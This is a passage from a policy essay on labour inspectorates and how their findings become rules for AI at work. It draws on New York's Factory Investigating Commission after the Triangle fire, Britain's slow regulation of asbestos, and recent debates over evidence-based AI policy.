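An inspectorate can also lean towards workers' organisations. Employers suspected the Massachusetts labour bureau of this in its first years, and some will suspect New York City of it now. Workers Justice Project, a campaign group, helped many of the couriers file their complaints against DoorDash. Before the settlement, DCWP had appeared with the same group to announce a lawsuit against another delivery company, Motoclick. Mayor Mamdani has set up an Office of Worker Power to support workers who organise, as Documented's *On Labor Day, Mamdani Announces City’s First Office to Organize Workers* reports. DoorDash is not neutral either, having spent $1.4 million trying to stop his election, according to *DoorDash Spent $1.4 Million Trying to Stop Mamdani From Becoming Mayor* (Bose and Hanzlik-Barend, 2026).

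The politics does not make the finding wrong, since the evidence came from pay data and DoorDash accepted that it had underpaid people. The next stage will be a harder test. DCWP is building software with Workers Justice Project and a Princeton University research group so that couriers can send it their trip and pay records directly. These couriers will be volunteers, like the Uber drivers who shared their trip files, so their records alone could exaggerate how often the company underpays. DoorDash must also hand over its own pay data every month for three years. If DCWP compares the two sources trip by trip, it will be able to find errors or omissions in either one. If it relied on the volunteers alone, the company could fairly object.

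Shutting unions out would be a mistake, because they appear to make inspections work better. Aaron Sojourner and Jooyoung Yang (2022) compared American workplaces where a union narrowly won a vote to represent the staff with those where it narrowly lost. The two groups should have been alike in most other ways. After a win, OSHA inspected more often, a workers' representative accompanied the inspector more often, and inspectors cited more violations and imposed higher penalties. Some of the extra visits probably came from complaints that workers had previously been afraid to make.

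The briefing on Britain's Fair Work Agency proposes letting unions bring enforcement cases to court themselves. That might help where the agency is too small to act, but it is a reason to keep inspecting separate from bringing cases. If a union can sue over a finding, the employer will want to know that the union did not write it. A workers' representative could walk round with the inspector, point out the screens that matter, and check the draft report for factual errors at the same time as the employer does. The inspector should note in the file any change that either side asks for, and whether she made it.

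Some workplaces have no union, and these often have the fewest limits on how software is used. The inspector would have to find representatives there herself, for example by picking a few workers from the payroll and asking whether they are willing. These workers know less about the law than a union official and have less protection if the manager resents their role, so the service would need to check a few months later that they still have their jobs and shifts.

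## How findings become rules

A well-staffed, independent inspectorate can still write accurate reports that change nothing, as the federal inspectors at Centralia did. Someone with the power to make rules has to act on what inspectors find.

The simplest way for findings to become rules is through the inspectors' own annual report. In his history *Two steps forward, one step back*, Eves, a former British factory inspector, treats the Victorian inspectors' reports as a detailed record of the legal changes needed to protect workers. The ILO convention also calls for inspectors to report abuses that no law covers. But a minister can choose not to act on such a report.

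A legislature can instead appoint a temporary commission to investigate and propose laws. Britain's 1833 Act followed a Royal Commission, one of whose members, Leonard Horner, later became an inspector. Massachusetts appointed a commission in 1910 to examine its factory inspection. According to the Department of Labor, the commission found that the state's police inspectors and health inspectors had orders not to communicate with each other.

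Ministries and inspectorates can also make rules themselves, under powers the legislature has already granted. From 1891 Britain's Home Secretary could declare a trade dangerous and propose special rules for it. By 1932 the Home Office had issued 43 codes on health hazards under a later version of this power.

Applying an existing law to new facts can be quicker still, as when CNIL used data protection law against Amazon's scanners. Bommasani and colleagues report that in 2023 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to review what their existing powers let them do about AI. They also describe a limit of this approach. In 1988 a student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that spread across the early internet and disabled many machines. A court convicted him under a 1986 computer fraud act, but the security flaws he had exploited remained.

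### New York after the Triangle fire

The Triangle Waist Company made women's blouses on the top three floors of a ten-storey building in Manhattan. On 25 March 1911 a fire there killed 146 people, most of them young women. Workers on the ninth floor found exits illegally locked, and the fire department's ladders reached only the seventh. The U.S. Department of Labor's *The New York Factory Investigating Commission* describes what followed. More than 100,000 people marched in mourning on 5 April. Reformers formed a Committee on Safety and lobbied in Albany, where a fire in the state capitol had just made legislators more receptive. On 30 June the governor signed an act creating the Factory Investigating Commission.

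The act let the commission compel witnesses to appear and produce their books and papers, gave it $10,000 for expenses, and set a deadline of 15 February 1912. Its nine unpaid members included five legislators. Robert Wagner, the majority leader of the state senate, was chairman, and Alfred E. Smith of the state assembly was his deputy. The union leader Samuel Gompers was also a member. Reformers had wanted an inquiry into more than fire. Frances Perkins, later US Secretary of Labor, recalled in reminiscences published by Columbia University that they knew of other dangers in factories and decided to "do the whole show while we were started".

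The New York State Factory Investigating Commission hired a doctor, George Price, to run the inspections. The commission's figures come from its *Preliminary Report of the Factory Investigating Commission* (1912) and *Second Report of the Factory Investigating Commission* (1913).

| | 1911 | 1912 |
|---|---|---|
| Workplaces in the general inspection | 1,836 | 1,338 |
| Workers employed there | 63,374 | 125,961 |
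| Cities covered | 9 | 45 |
| Public hearings | 22 | 30 |
| Witnesses | 222 | 259 |
| Pages of testimony | 3,489 | 3,557 |

The commission held seven more hearings in late 1912 on its draft bills. It spent only $5,500 on inspections and expert fees in the first year, or about $3 a workplace. Over the two years it reached about 8 per cent of the state's 40,000 factories. It did not choose the factories at random, so its figures cannot show how common each danger was across the state. They could still reveal serious problems. Only 41 of the 359 chemical plants its investigators visited had fans to remove poisonous gas and dust.

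Some investigators took jobs in canneries to see the conditions, and the commissioners visited about fifty factories themselves. Employers' lawyers could cross-examine the commission's inspectors. In the autumn of 1912 the commission sent about thirty draft bills to several thousand people and asked for criticism. It had not yet endorsed any of them, and some of its members opposed some of the drafts.

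The commission delivered its first report on 1 March 1912, two weeks after the date set in the act. It had partly covered 20 of the state's 248 industries, and warned that "hasty and ill-considered legislation is worse than none". It therefore proposed laws only where it thought it knew enough. The legislature passed eight of its bills that year. They covered matters such as fire drills, sprinklers and smoking, and gave the Commissioner of Labor power to act quickly against unsanitary factories. One required factories to register, which gave the state's inspectors a list to sample from.

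The legislature also gave the commission more time. It passed at least twenty more of the commission's bills in 1913 and another three in 1914, according to the commission's list in Mission US's *Results of the New York State Factory Investigating Commission, 1915* (2020). These laws covered fire exits, ventilation, women's night work in factories and the employment of children under 14 in cannery sheds and tenements. Labor Arts' *State Response* puts the total at 36 laws. The U.S. Department of Labor counts 20, but only includes laws on safety and health.

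One of the 1913 laws changed how the state made rules. The commission had found some parts of the labour law too rigid to enforce fairly and others so vague that they depended on one official's judgement. It proposed that the legislature set general requirements and leave the details to an Industrial Board, made up of the Commissioner of Labor and four members appointed by the governor. The board could inspect factories, summon witnesses and change its rules as machinery changed. The commissioner would enforce the rules but could not veto them or write them alone, as the British inspectors of 1833 could.

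Employers fought back after the legislature removed a supportive governor in 1913. They accused the commission of using inexperienced investigators and making sensational charges, and their allies introduced bills to exempt workplaces by narrowing the definition of "factory". Many of the bills passed in 1915, but the governor at the time vetoed all but one.

### Asbestos in Britain

Britain's first rules on asbestos came 33 years after the first warning, even though the country already had inspectors with a right of entry, annual reports that the government published, and a Home Secretary who could propose rules for dangerous trades.

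In the inspectors' report for 1898, Adelaide Anderson, the Chief Lady Inspector, listed asbestos among four dusty trades that had demonstrably harmed workers. One works she visited made almost no attempt to control the dust. Her colleague Lucy Deane reported that the medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and found sharp, jagged particles like glass. Anderson returned to the subject several times, but briefly. Her discussion in the 1899 report took up less than six lines of 536 pages (Bartrip 1998, *Too little, too late?*).

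In 1906, the London doctor Montague Murray told a government inquiry about a 33-year-old patient who had worked with asbestos for fourteen years. The man had said that ten people were working in his room when he started and that he was the only one still alive. In *Asbestos*, a history for the European Environment Agency, Gee and Greenberg report that nobody checked the claim.

Checking the patient's account would have taken little effort. Suppose one in ten young workers of the time would normally have died over fourteen years. The chance of all nine colleagues dying would then be one in a billion. Even if the patient had exaggerated and only four had died, the chance of at least that many deaths would be less than one in a hundred. Tuberculosis spreading through one room might have explained the deaths, so the check could not have proved that asbestos caused them, but it would have justified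 a proper study.

The inspectorate looked into asbestos again in 1912 and 1917, decided there was too little evidence to act, and never published the 1917 results. In 1924 a pathologist described the death of Nellie Kershaw, an asbestos spinner from Rochdale, in the *British Medical Journal*. In 1928, after Glasgow's medical officer reported another case, the inspectorate asked Edward Merewether, one of its doctors, to investigate. Merewether and an engineer, Charles Price, published their findings as *Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs* (1930).

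Merewether had examined 363 workers, and about a quarter had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. The disease affected 66 per cent of those who had worked with asbestos for 20 years or more and none of those who had worked with it for less than four. The true figures were probably higher, because he saw only people still well enough to work.

Officials then moved fairly quickly. They began talks with manufacturers in mid-1930 and consulted the Trades Union Congress the following spring. The rules, dated 31 December 1931, took effect on 1 March 1932. Merewether's study had begun 30 years after the first warning, and the rules took effect four years after that.

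### Why New York acted and Britain waited

Bartrip thinks people who accuse the inspectors of delay are judging with hindsight. The early warnings were a few lines in long reports, and fewer than 4,000 people worked in the industry in 1921. Asbestosis developed slowly and looked like tuberculosis, and inspectors did not see the sick because they had left the factory. He points out that nobody involved at the time complained of delay. But Thomas Legge, the medical inspector who had examined the dust for Deane, later wrote that opportunities for discovery and prevention "were badly missed".

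Gee and Greenberg blame the authorities for ignoring competent observers. They quote Deane's 1898 explanation that only comparative death statistics could convincingly prove harm, and that she lacked the time and opportunity to obtain them. I find this the most telling evidence in the dispute. Bartrip's reasons explain why inspectors could not have proved the danger by walking through factories, but Deane had already identified the study they needed, and nobody was required to respond to her report or fund the study.

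New York differed in several ways. The Triangle deaths happened in one afternoon in front of a crowd, whereas asbestos workers died years apart, often after they had left the job. The New York commission had a budget and a reporting deadline, and its chairman could steer its bills through the senate himself. Organised reformers and unions kept up the pressure. In Britain, the Home Secretary could have proposed rules for asbestos at any time after 1898, so the law was not the obstacle.

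Most harms from AI at work build up slowly, like those from asbestos, rather than happening suddenly, like the Triangle fire. A sore shoulder or a missing half-hour's pay does not bring 100,000 people onto the streets, as the fire did. But New York's commission used the public attention after the fire to also study slow harms, including lead poisoning. A government could do the same after a scandal over one employer's software, if it had investigators ready.

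### The objection that asking for evidence delays protection

Critics of putting inspections before rules can cite the history of asbestos. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding too much proof before regulating leads governments to neglect real risks, and that industries have long exploited this.

Casper and colleagues argue in part that the available evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose, and they fund or employ many of the researchers. Harms that are hard to measure get less attention than those a laboratory test can detect. Companies also have a reason not to look for dangers, because a written record of one can be used against them in court. Casper and colleagues cite legal advice that warns engineers about mentioning dangers in emails.

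They also point to industries that called for more research to postpone regulation, as in the debates on tobacco and climate change. They print three unattributed quotations and ask readers to guess the subject of each. One comes from a doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965, another from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and the third from members of Congress who opposed California's 2024 AI bill.

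The history of tobacco shows that some people ask for evidence in bad faith, but it doesn't show that everyone does. The argument that the evidence is skewed is stronger for AI at work. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, a policy adviser, who said there had not been "massive evidence" of AI discrimination. The people suing Workday could not get the applicant data or bias tests that might have provided such evidence.

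Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that poor understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to pass process rules immediately. They list 15 goals, including government institutes, registration of models, risk assessments, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

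This is close to the case for inspecting first, since an inspectorate also exists to produce evidence. But process rules can fail too. New York City's hiring law is one, and few employers have published an audit under it. Casper and colleagues call the risk of some unintended paperwork practically negligible, but they have in mind the few companies that build the most advanced models. The burden would be harder to dismiss for thousands of small employers, especially if nobody checked the paperwork.

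### Laws that produce evidence

Bommasani and colleagues wrote the 2025 California report at Newsom's request after he vetoed the 2024 bill. They start from what the International AI Safety Report calls the "evidence dilemma": governments that act early on little evidence may adopt measures that do not work, while those that wait may find it too late to prevent the harm. They would accept evidence beyond observed harm, including simulations and comparisons with the past, and point out that nobody has to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause extensive harm. They also recommend laws that generate evidence through public disclosure, access for outside researchers and reports of harm.

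Casper and colleagues criticised an earlier article on evidence-based AI policy because five of its seventeen authors had company ties that it did not list. Two of the five, Fei-Fei Li and Percy Liang, also worked on the California report, so it faces the same accusation of conflicts of interest, at least indirectly. This is a reason to check the report's argument carefully, but the two groups largely agree on what governments should do now. They differ more on how much proof to demand before imposing strict limits.

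A simple calculation can show when waiting makes sense. Suppose an early rule would prevent a share a of the harm, while a rule based on T years of inspections would prevent a larger share b. Suppose also that whichever rule the legislature chooses must last until year L. The early rule prevents a × L years' worth of harm and the later one b × (L − T). Waiting prevents more harm only if

T < L × (1 − a/b)

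Suppose the early rule would prevent 30 per cent of the harm while in force, and the later one 60 per cent. If both would stop being useful ten years from now, it is worth waiting up to five years for the later rule. If changes in software would make both useless in three years, it is worth waiting only up to 18 months.

If the legislature can replace the early rule once the findings arrive, waiting prevents no extra harm. The calculation leaves out employers' cost of complying with a bad rule and legislators' reluctance to reopen a rule they have just passed. Those are the best remaining reasons to wait, and they are weaker for rules that expire or that a board can change.

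### Deadlines

New York's commission had less than eight months to report, and the deadline helped produce eight laws while most industries remained unstudied. An inspectorate for AI at work could likewise be required to publish its first findings by a set deadline, such as a year, even if it had not finished.

Such a deadline is weak because it binds the investigators but not the people who make the rules. The EU wrote dates into the AI Act and then postponed the duties for high-risk systems by sixteen months. A legislature could instead write a default rule at the start that takes effect on a fixed date unless legislators vote otherwise. Industry would then have to argue publicly for a change, instead of benefiting when the legislature does nothing. A later legislature could still repeal the default.

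### Thresholds agreed in advance

Legislators can also decide before the inspections what finding would justify a rule. This stops either side from moving the goalposts afterwards. The following threshold is an illustration, and its numbers are invented:

- **Harm:** payroll software deducts pay for breaks that workers did not take.
- **Evidence:** inspectors visit 400 workplaces chosen at random from those with automatic deductions.
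- **Trigger:** they find the harm at nine or more of them, which is just over 2 per cent.
- **Result:** within 90 days, the labour ministry must require employers to get the worker's confirmation before deducting a break.

The visits will trigger the rule about 85 per cent of the time if the true prevalence is 3 per cent, but only about 2 per cent of the time if it is 1 per cent. Industry might ask for more certainty by demanding that the whole margin of error lie above 2 per cent. Inspectors would then need to find 16 cases, which would happen only about 15 per cent of the time at a true prevalence of 3 per cent. A technical-sounding request like this could therefore block most justified rules.

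Missed cases have a similar effect. If inspectors detect only 60 per cent of cases, the original trigger works about 30 per cent of the time at a true prevalence of 3 per cent. The legislature should therefore set the trigger lower or correct the count for the detection rate.

Britain's asbestos rules show how a threshold can go wrong. Merewether had noticed relatively little disease among spinners, so he advised keeping dust below the level in their workrooms. A committee of two inspectors and three manufacturers' representatives then set its "dust datum" at the level produced by one kind of spinning. Employers generally had to control dust only above that level. The unions wanted the rules to cover this kind of spinning too, but the inspectorate refused.

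The datum was based on what doctors knew about asbestosis in 1930 and did not account for lung cancer or mesothelioma, a cancer that can follow a few months' exposure. The rules also left out many people who used asbestos products, such as insulation workers. Gee and Greenberg add that the authorities brought only two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968. Bartrip defends the rules by noting that recorded asbestosis deaths only doubled between 1931 and 1957, while asbestos imports grew more than sevenfold. But people who died in 1957 had usually breathed the dust many years earlier, when imports were lower, so this comparison makes the rules look more effective than they were.

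Bommasani and colleagues recommend that governments be able to change what a threshold measures as well as its level. For AI at work, a threshold for warehouse injuries might need to count light-duty cases as well as days off, since robots may raise one while lowering the other. The people who set thresholds also need their own data. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments on US AI policy, uses the term "information capture" for companies gaining control of decisions through the volume and complexity of what they submit. This is harder for companies to do when inspectors have read the logs themselves.

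### Temporary orders and duties to reply

A temporary order can protect workers while a study continues. For instance, a ministry could suspend automatic write-ups for slow work for six months and have inspectors compare injuries before and after. The order would lapse unless the findings supported it. Six months may be too short to detect a change in injuries at a few sites, so the order would have to cover many warehouses.

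Courts can also limit such orders. OSHA may issue an emergency standard without the usual consultation if workers face grave danger. It did so for asbestos in November 1983, but a federal appeals court struck the standard down the following March because OSHA had not shown that the emergency measure was necessary. OSHA issued the permanent standard in 1986. An inspectorate's findings could help a ministry defend an order, but a new inspectorate would have few findings.

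A duty to answer inspectors' reports is less demanding and would have helped Lucy Deane. The US Secretary of Transportation must reply within 90 days to recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot make rules. The secretary can refuse, and even accepted recommendations may take years to carry out. The board began calling for automatic train control after a collision in Connecticut in 1969, but Congress did not require it until 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people.

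A reply is more useful if it must include something others can check. A labour ministry could be required to choose between making a rule, using an existing law, paying for a named study by a set date, or explaining why the harm does not justify action. Under that requirement, Britain's Home Office could still have refused to act on asbestos in 1899, but it would have had to give Deane a published reason.

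### When the software changes before the study ends

Gee and Greenberg describe a problem they call the "latency lacuna". Asbestos diseases take ten to forty years to appear. By the time researchers had measured the effect of one level of dust, factories had become cleaner, and employers could say that the findings no longer applied, which nobody could disprove for another few decades.

Employers and vendors can make the same argument about AI much sooner, since a vendor may replace its model several times during a study as long as the one at US West. How much this matters depends on what the study measures. If injuries rise when packers must scan more than a certain number of items an hour, the finding still holds after the vendor updates its program, because the update doesn't change how much strain workers' shoulders can take. But a finding that one version of a hiring model marks down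 older applicants may be out of date within weeks.

For pace, pay and working hours, a legislature can therefore write lasting rules about what happens to workers, whatever software the employer uses. For ranking models, it would do better to require employers and providers to keep each version and its data, and to let inspectors repeat a standard test whenever the model changes. The founders of New York's Industrial Board wanted a similar division, with broad duties in the statute and details that officials could revise. Inspectors would still sometimes test a model that has already been replaced, but a provider could no longer end the inquiry by releasing a new one.
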